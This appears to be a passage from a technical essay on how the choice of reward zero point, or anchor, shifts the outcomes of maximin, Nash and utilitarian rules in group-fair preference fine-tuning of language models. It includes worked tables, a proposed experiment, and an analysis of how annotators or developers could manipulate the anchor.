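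| Wordings of B | Chance of A under maximin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 10 | 7% |

Nobody's preferences have changed, but most policies in the larger space nearly always give some version of B, so giving A only 7% of the time is enough to beat half of them for group 1.

This matters a great deal for text, where almost every string of words is gibberish. A policy drawn uniformly at random from all possible policies would almost always produce nonsense, so any sensible policy would score close to 100% for every group. A developer could measure only policies near the starting model, but would then have to decide how near. The starting model would also again influence who counts as worst off. Computation is another obstacle, since Alamdari and colleagues show that several of their voting rules are hard to compute even in problems with a manageable list of actions.

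### Beating every rival policy

Zhong and colleagues offer a method that doesn't require people's preferences to fit a reward function at all. For each party m and each pair of answers, they estimate a margin:

N_m(a, b) = 2 · P_m(a preferred to b) − 1

The margin is 1 if the party always prefers a, 0 if it is evenly split, and −1 if it always prefers b. They average the margins over the parties to get N(a, b), then choose the answer probabilities p that solve

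maximise over p: min_q Σ p(a) · q(b) · N(a, b)

where q is any rival policy. The solution is called a von Neumann winner. A rival can always tie by copying the policy, so the best guarantee anyone can achieve is an average margin of zero, and such a policy always exists. This holds even when preferences go round in a circle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, the von Neumann winner gives each answer a third of the time.

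The minimum here is over rival policies rather than groups, so it guarantees that no alternative would win in comparisons averaged across the parties, but one group can still do very badly. Suppose two groups prefer A to B by a reward of 2 and a third prefers B by 6. The average margin is 0.18 in favour of A, so the von Neumann winner always gives A. Even maximising the utilitarian sum would give B, because the third group's 6 exceeds the other two groups' combined 4. A margin can't go above 1, so a large loss to one group counts for little more than a moderate one.

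With only two parties that have Bradley–Terry preferences, the rule agrees with the sum, because A has a positive average margin over B exactly when the two parties' reward differences add up to more than zero. In the opening example of Zhong and colleagues' paper, where the rewards are (1, ½, 0) and (0, ½, 1), every average margin is zero. Every policy is therefore a von Neumann winner, including one that always gives A, the second party's least favourite answer. Keeping the parties' data separate doesn't help identify the compromise B if the rule then averages their margins.

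With limited data, Zhong and colleagues reduce each margin to allow for uncertainty, based on the party with the fewest comparisons of that pair. They prove that no rival policy can then beat the chosen one by more than a small amount, which shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If each party's preferences are also consistent, the chosen policy rarely gives an answer when every party likes some other answer at least as much. Neither result guarantees a minimum for any one party.

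A developer could protect the worst-off group by choosing the policy whose lowest margin, across all groups and rival policies, is as high as possible. In the two-answer case, group 1 prefers A by a margin of 0.905 and group 2 prefers B by 0.462. The rule then picks the policy that gives A 66% of the time, which loses by at most 0.306 in either group. But each group's strongest rival is the policy that group likes best, so this rule brings back the best-outcome anchor, with regret measured in win rates.

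### Asking whether an answer is good

If annotators label single answers good or bad instead of comparing them, a reward model can use the formula

P(good | x, y) = σ(r(x, y))

Adding a constant to the rewards now changes the predictions. An answer with a reward of 1 should get a "good" label 73% of the time, and adding 1 would raise this to 88%. With enough labels, we can therefore tell which reward level fits. An answer with a reward of zero should get a "good" label from the group half of the time.

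Another approach is to let annotators reject both answers. This outside option, "no answer", has a reward of zero, and the probability of choosing each option is proportional to the exponential of its reward. The table shows the predicted choices for two sets of rewards with the same gap between answers A and B.

| Rewards for A and B | Pick A | Pick B | Prefer no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
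| 2 and 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |

People who pick one of the answers choose A over B at the same odds in both rows, so ordinary comparisons wouldn't reveal a difference between the rows. The difference shows up in the share of people who prefer no answer. Unlike a canned refusal, the no-answer option also lets annotators consider what they would do without the model.

To compare groups by these levels, a developer has to assume that the groups apply the same standard. Suppose an answer gives patients and doctors the same benefit, worth 2 on a common scale. Patients usually call an answer good if its benefit is above 1, and doctors if it is above 3. The learned rewards are then 1 for patients and −1 for doctors, so maximin treats the doctors as worse off because they are harder to please. People who are used to poor service may call a mediocre answer good and so appear well served. A developer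 can't tell from the labels whether a group has a higher standard or gets a smaller benefit. Similarly, "better than no answer" is an easier standard to meet for people with no other source of help than for people with good alternatives.

Labels also don't help if the training method discards the level. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a language model directly on good and bad labels. Its name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO calculates an answer's implied reward, β ln[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], and compares it with

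z_0 = β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference point z_0 is the average implied reward of the policy's own answers. Training pushes good answers above z_0 and bad ones below it. The reference point therefore depends on how far the model has moved, not on what any group considers acceptable. A group may call every answer to a prompt bad, but the policy can't make all of them less likely, because its probabilities must add up to 1. A developer who wants to compare groups' reward levels would need to fit a separate reward model to the labels.

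Group Relative Policy Optimization can also remove the reward level. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) converts people's ratings into rewards between 0 and 1 and trains with this algorithm. The algorithm subtracts the average reward for each prompt, so rewards of 0.2 and 0.4 become the same as rewards of 0.6 and 0.8.

With pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation that the algorithm divides by is √(ρ(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the share of answers that pass. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) shows that the average size of a group's training signal is proportional to this standard deviation, which is 0.5 for a group that passes half the answers and 0.3 for one that passes either 10% or 90%. A group that rejects nearly everything therefore has no more influence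 than one that accepts nearly everything. The paper proposes subtracting each group's own past average and dividing by its own past standard deviation, which evens out the groups' influence but still removes their reward levels. To help the worst-off group, a developer has to compare the groups' ratings before normalising them.

### Asking what an answer is worth

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, ask people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. They argue that how often people prefer an answer is a poor measure of how much the improvement matters. Removing an obvious spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice would each make nearly everyone prefer the new answer, so a Bradley–Terry model would give both improvements about the same large reward gap.

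They collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five labellers, who reported taking roughly 6 to 10% longer than with ordinary comparisons. To fit rewards to the stated amounts w, they minimise

Σ (r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

In one experiment, labellers compared two models that differed on only three prompts and said which they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. The amounts therefore seem to contain information about what is at stake that simple choices leave out.

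Willingness to pay can supply a unit for rewards, which anchors don't, but it doesn't fix a zero. Whitfill and Slocum prove that it leaves a separate constant undetermined for each prompt, as ordinary comparisons do. To fix the zero, a developer would have to ask how much people would pay for an answer compared with getting none.

Even then, comparing groups in dollars assumes that a dollar is worth the same to each. Suppose the model's answers benefit two groups equally, but members of the poorer group would pay $2 for them and members of the richer group $10. Applying maximin to these amounts treats the poorer group as worse off, so training improves its answers first. Maximizing the utilitarian sum favors the richer group instead, because an equal improvement for that group adds more dollars. People can also exaggerate the amounts they state, because Whitfill and Slocum don't collect the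 money.

Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation. This suits their purpose, because they treat the developer as having a single set of preferences and don't try to balance the interests of different groups. Dividing this way across groups would remove differences in need as well as differences in wealth. If patients' amounts vary widely because some answers affect their health, and doctors' amounts vary little because doctors can look things up, the division makes the two groups' stakes look the same.

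## One case worked through every anchor

A small example lets us compare the anchors directly. Suppose a model can give four answers to a prompt. Answer A is a standard refusal, and the starting model gives each answer a quarter of the time. Two groups have these rewards, with the refusal's reward set to zero for both:

| | A (refusal) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 1.25 |
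| Group 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Group 1 likes B best by a wide margin. Group 2 likes D best and slightly prefers a refusal to B. C is each group's second choice.

For now, the model must always give the same answer, and we ignore the KL penalty. The next table shows both groups' gains from each answer, with group 1's first.

| Anchor | A | B | C | D | Worse off under C | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
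| Refusal | 0, 0 | 8, −1 | 3, 1 | 1.25, 2 | Group 2 | D |
| Worst answer | 0, 1 | 8, 0 | 3, 2 | 1.25, 3 | Group 2 | C |
| Starting model | −3.06, −0.5 | 4.94, −1.5 | −0.06, 0.5 | −1.81, 1.5 | Group 1 | C |
| Best answer | −8, −2 | 0, −3 | −5, −1 | −6.75, 0 | Group 1 | B |
| 0-to-1 range | 0, 0.33 | 1, 0 | 0.38, 0.67 | 0.16, 1 | Group 1 | C |

Every row fits the same comparisons equally well, yet maximin picks B, C or D depending on the anchor.

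The choice also depends on the rule for combining the gains. When gains are measured from the refusal, the Nash product is 3 for C and 2.5 for D, so it picks C, while maximin picks D. The utilitarian sum picks B in the first four rows. In the last row it picks D, because rescaling both groups' rewards to a 0-to-1 range changes their units as well as their zeros.

In the starting-model row, even the best answer leaves group 1 slightly below its anchor. The earlier guarantee that no group loses on average relied on being able to keep the starting model. That isn't possible here, because the starting model gives all four answers and this example allows only one. The Nash product has no valid choice in this row. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) states that a Nash bargaining problem needs at least one outcome that leaves every party at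 or above its fallback, and no single answer here does that.

### The number behind the results

In the first four rows, maximin's choice depends only on a_1 − a_2.

| a_1 − a_2 | Choice | Anchors in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | D | Refusal (0) |
| 0.25 to 4 | C | Worst answer (1), starting model (2.56) |
| Above 4 | B | Best answer (6) |

If the model gives C, group 1 becomes the worse-off group once the difference passes 2. A difference of 2 is well inside the range where maximin picks C, so two developers can disagree about which group is worse off and still choose the same answer.

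*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a general formula that fixes the average reward under an "anchor policy", which may always take one action, choose uniformly, or copy observed behaviour. The refusal and the starting model are both special cases. If two groups share an anchor policy, a_1 − a_2 is the average of r_1 − r_2 over that policy's answers. Since r_1 − r_2 is 0 for A, 9 for B, 2 for C and −0.75 for D, a_1 − a_2 can take any value from −0.75 to 9, depending on the policy.

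A developer can also end up with the starting-model anchor without meaning to. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) follows a common statistical convention by making the scores of all items sum to zero. If we did this for each group here, we would subtract 3.0625 from group 1's rewards and 0.5 from group 2's. These are the groups' average rewards under the starting model.

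Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, call normalisation crucial for maximin, because a reward that is lower than the others for every response would largely determine the policy. They list two existing conventions, subtracting the lowest reward and converting rewards to z-scores, but instead subtract β ln Z_g, the best score that group g could attain with the KL penalty. This is a version of the best-outcome anchor. In the four-answer case with β = 1, the anchors are 6.62 and 1.05, a difference of 5.57, and the choice is B. Raising β moves each anchor towards the group's average reward under the starting model, and the choice changes to C when β exceeds about 3.15.

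Wang, Gui and colleagues show that their normalisation makes the groups' reward ranges overlap, so that no group scores below another on every response. Subtracting the refusal's reward also makes the ranges overlap, because every group then gives the refusal a zero. Overlap is therefore not a reason to prefer one of these anchors to the other.

### Allowing mixtures of answers

If the model can randomise, it no longer has any reason to give C. Giving B 26% of the time and D 74% of the time yields average rewards of 3 for group 1 and 1.22 for group 2, compared with 3 and 1 for C. Every Pareto-optimal policy uses only B and D. If p is the chance of B, then

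V_1 = 1.25 + 6.75p and V_2 = 2 − 3p

Maximin makes the two gains equal, which gives

p = (0.75 + a_1 − a_2) / 9.75

as long as this is between 0 and 1. For the 0-to-1 range, we equalise the groups' shares instead.

| Anchor | Chance of B | Chance of D | Group 1's value | Group 2's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 8% | 92% | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Worst answer | 18% | 82% | 2.46 | 1.46 |
| Starting model | 34% | 66% | 3.54 | 0.98 |
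| 0-to-1 range | 46% | 54% | 4.34 | 0.63 |
| Best answer | 69% | 31% | 5.92 | −0.08 |

With single answers, a small change in the anchors usually made no difference. Now each extra point in a_1 − a_2 raises the chance of B by about 10 percentage points, from a difference of −0.75, where the model always gives D, to 9, where it always gives B. A shared anchor policy can reach the same limits, so a developer could obtain any Pareto-optimal result by choosing that policy.

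The Nash product measured from the refusal gives B 24% of the time, three times as often as maximin does. The two rules can give much closer results. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two people divide a pie. The first person's utility equals their share, and the second person's utility is the square root of their share. The Nash product gives the first person 67% of the pie, and maximin gives them 62%.

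Mixing looks better than C only if average reward is the right measure. Group 1's average reward is the same under C as under the mixture with 26% B. But its members would prefer the mixture's answer to C only 37% of the time, because the mixture usually gives them D, which they like less than C.

### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published experiment in preference fine-tuning that changes only the anchor and keeps the data and training the same.

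The closest design comes from medical prediction. Konti and colleagues train one network architecture to minimise either the highest group loss or the largest amount by which any group's loss exceeds its reference loss. They test both objectives with and without additional losses that align the groups' features, using ten random seeds. Comparing the two objectives isolates the effect of subtracting a reference, but only for prediction losses, which already have a meaningful zero.

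In preference fine-tuning, the MPO experiments compare two conventions, though the comparison also varies other things. Wang, Gui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B for three goals and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to compare the results with the starting model. The table shows the percentage of wins, excluding ties.

| Method | β | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF with z-scores | 0.1 | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 |
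| MPO | 0.1 | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| MaxMin-RLHF with z-scores | 0.5 | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 |
| MPO | 0.5 | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 |

MPO has the higher minimum in both settings, by 1.7 and 7 points. The anchor may explain little of this difference, because MPO combines models trained separately with DPO for each goal, while the MaxMin runs used reinforcement learning with three public reward models.

Other studies vary the welfare rule but keep the zero fixed. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies whose AI-generated preference labels to replace with human ones when the budget is limited. It holds the models' predictions fixed and varies how strongly the rule favours people whose preferences the labels represent badly. The main experiments always add 0.5 to everyone's score, which makes no difference to maximin but does affect the paper's softer rule. At the strongest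 setting compared, an equal improvement counts 2.7 times as much for someone with a score of 0.6 as for someone with 0.8. With a constant close to zero, it would count 5.6 times as much. Zhong and colleagues similarly set C_0 to 8.5 throughout their simulation of 24 parties.

Someone could first test the anchors without a language model, using the public data and code from the coffee study by Brodkey and colleagues. In that study, the algorithm learned from one simulated comparison per person, and the researchers measured welfare with held-back ratings. The test would fit a reward for each group from simulated comparisons, find the maximin policy under each anchor, and check which policy gives the worst-off group the highest held-back ratings. It would still assume that a rating of 7 means the same in every group, but it would use information that the comparisons lack.

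The full experiment would fine-tune a language model for groups that want conflicting answers to the same prompts. The researchers would train the group reward models once and reuse them in several runs of the same training loop. The prompts, KL limit and random seeds would stay fixed, and only the numbers subtracted from the group values would change. One run should add a large arbitrary constant to one group's rewards to show how much damage an unnoticed offset can do.

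Each resulting model needs testing under every anchor, including those it wasn't trained on. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) makes this kind of comparison for uncertainty about a single user's preferences. On the same synthetic data, solutions that minimised worst-case regret had lower regret, and those that maximised worst-case utility had higher utility. For language models, the researchers would also need new annotators from each group to judge the answers. To detect a 5-point difference between two models' win rates with 80% power, they would need about 1,600 judgements per model for each group, far more than the 50 prompts in the MaxMin-RLHF evaluation.

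### Checking how far a result depends on the anchor

Developers can check their own results without waiting for such an experiment. With two groups and a list of candidate policies, such as saved checkpoints, the calculation is short:

1. Estimate both groups' values for every policy, and drop any policy that another one beats for both groups.
2. Sort the rest from the lowest to the highest value for group 1. Group 2's values then run from highest to lowest.
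3. For each neighbouring pair, subtract group 2's value under the later policy from group 1's value under the earlier one. Maximin switches to the later policy when a_1 − a_2 passes this number.

In the four-answer case, the order is D, C, B. The switch from D to C comes at 1.25 − 1 = 0.25, and the switch from C to B comes at 3 − (−1) = 4.

For any number of groups, if no anchor moves by more than δ, no policy's lowest gain changes by more than δ. So the chosen policy stays the same as long as δ is less than half the gap between its lowest gain and the runner-up's. Measured from the refusal, D's lowest gain is 1.25 and C's is 1, so D is still chosen as long as each anchor is off by less than 0.125.

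That margin is very small compared with normal estimation errors. Suppose each group compares the refusal with D 100 times, and we already know the gaps between the other answers. The estimate of a_1 − a_2 then has a standard error of about 0.39, so it has roughly a 26% chance of landing above 0.25 and making the developer pick C by mistake. The best-answer anchor selects B only if group 1's reward for B is above 6, which means group 1 chooses B over the refusal more than 99.75% of the time. But a few hundred comparisons can't reliably distinguish a reward of 6 from one of 8.

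For a policy that comes out of training, the developer would normally have to retrain at several anchor differences. MPO suggests a cheaper way. It builds the policy for any set of group weights from models trained for each group separately:

π_w(y | x) ∝ ν_1(y | x)^w_1 × … × ν_n(y | x)^w_n

Changing the anchors changes only the weights, so a developer with one model per group could try many anchors by repeating the search for weights, without further reinforcement learning.

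A paper that claims to help the worst-off group should let readers repeat the check. It should report:

- the anchor, the reason for measuring gains from it, and whether the researchers chose it before seeing the results;
- each group's average reward under the reference, the starting model and the final model, all from the same saved reward model;
- the range of anchor differences over which the main result holds;
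- how often the training loop selected each group;
- how many comparisons included the reference, and how often it won.

If a plausible change of anchor reverses the result, the developer can present the alternatives. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) notes that work on RLHF usually assumes one welfare function and optimises one policy. It proposes a small portfolio of policies instead. In the four-answer case, if each policy gives a single answer, a portfolio of B, C and D covers every possible anchor difference. The people responsible could choose between those three answers, which may be easier than choosing between anchors.

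### Who can exploit the choice

In the four-answer case, a developer who wants B, C or D can use that answer as the reference and defend it as "the answer our current product gives". A less obvious method is to average several references. An equal mix of refusals and B answers gives an anchor difference of 4.5, which is enough to select B. Committing to a reference before training prevents this only if the developer doesn't already know how the groups rate the answers.

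Annotators can also influence the anchor by overstating how much they like the reference. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) notes that parties to a bargain often treat their fallback strategically.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that MaxMin-RLHF can reward dishonest feedback. In their example, two labellers judge two answers, X and Y.

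| | Labeller 1: X | Labeller 1: Y | Labeller 2: X | Labeller 2: Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 | X |
| Labeller 1 lies | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 | Y |

Labeller 1 raises their true reward from 0.5 to 0.75 by pretending to dislike a feature of X. The comparisons show only that the gap between X and Y has grown from 0.25 to 0.75. Labeller 1's inferred reward for X falls to zero because the example uses linear rewards with a fixed origin for the features. If we set both labellers' rewards for X to zero, maximin would choose X with or without the lie, because labeller 2 is worse off with Y.

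A reference prevents this lie, but others are still possible. The table shows how one group could gain by misreporting a single reward in the four-answer case, if the other group reports honestly and the model must give one answer.

| Anchor | Honest choice | Misreport | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | D | Group 1 overstates A by 0.25 to 3 | C |
| Worst answer | C | Group 2 overstates B by 0.75 to 2.25 | D |
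| Starting model | C | Group 1 overstates B by more than 5.75 | B |
| Best answer | B | Group 2 overstates D by 2 to 5.75 | C |

Exploiting the refusal anchor takes the smallest lie. Group 1's members honestly choose D over the refusal 78% of the time and only have to lower this to just under 73%, which would be hard to detect. If they overstate the refusal by more than 3, the rule picks the refusal, their least favourite answer. To exploit the best-answer anchor, group 2's members have to choose D over C at least 95% of the time instead of 73%.

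The starting-model anchor requires the largest lie because each answer contributes only a quarter of the average. But if the model can mix answers, even a tiny lie helps the group that tells it. With the refusal anchor, each 0.1 by which group 1 overstates its reward for the refusal raises the chance of B by about 1 percentage point.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that if a method never gives any of k labellers a reason to lie, then in the worst case it achieves at most 1/k of the highest possible average welfare. The proof uses a classic result that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must follow one fixed voter, choose between two fixed options, or pick at random among rules of these kinds.

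One proposed compromise takes the median of the labellers' reward weights for each feature. Under certain assumptions about the available policies, a labeller can gain only a little by lying, and less as the amount of data grows. But the method aims at average welfare, and a median across groups would ignore a minority with unusual preferences, the kind of group maximin is supposed to protect. A developer could instead take the median within each group when estimating that group's reward for the reference. A few dishonest members would then have little effect on the anchor, though a coordinated majority of the group could still move it.

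It also helps if annotators don't know which answer is the reference. A canned refusal is easy to recognise, so annotators who know how the method works can favour it deliberately. Samples from the starting model are harder to pick out when the developer mixes them with answers from other models.
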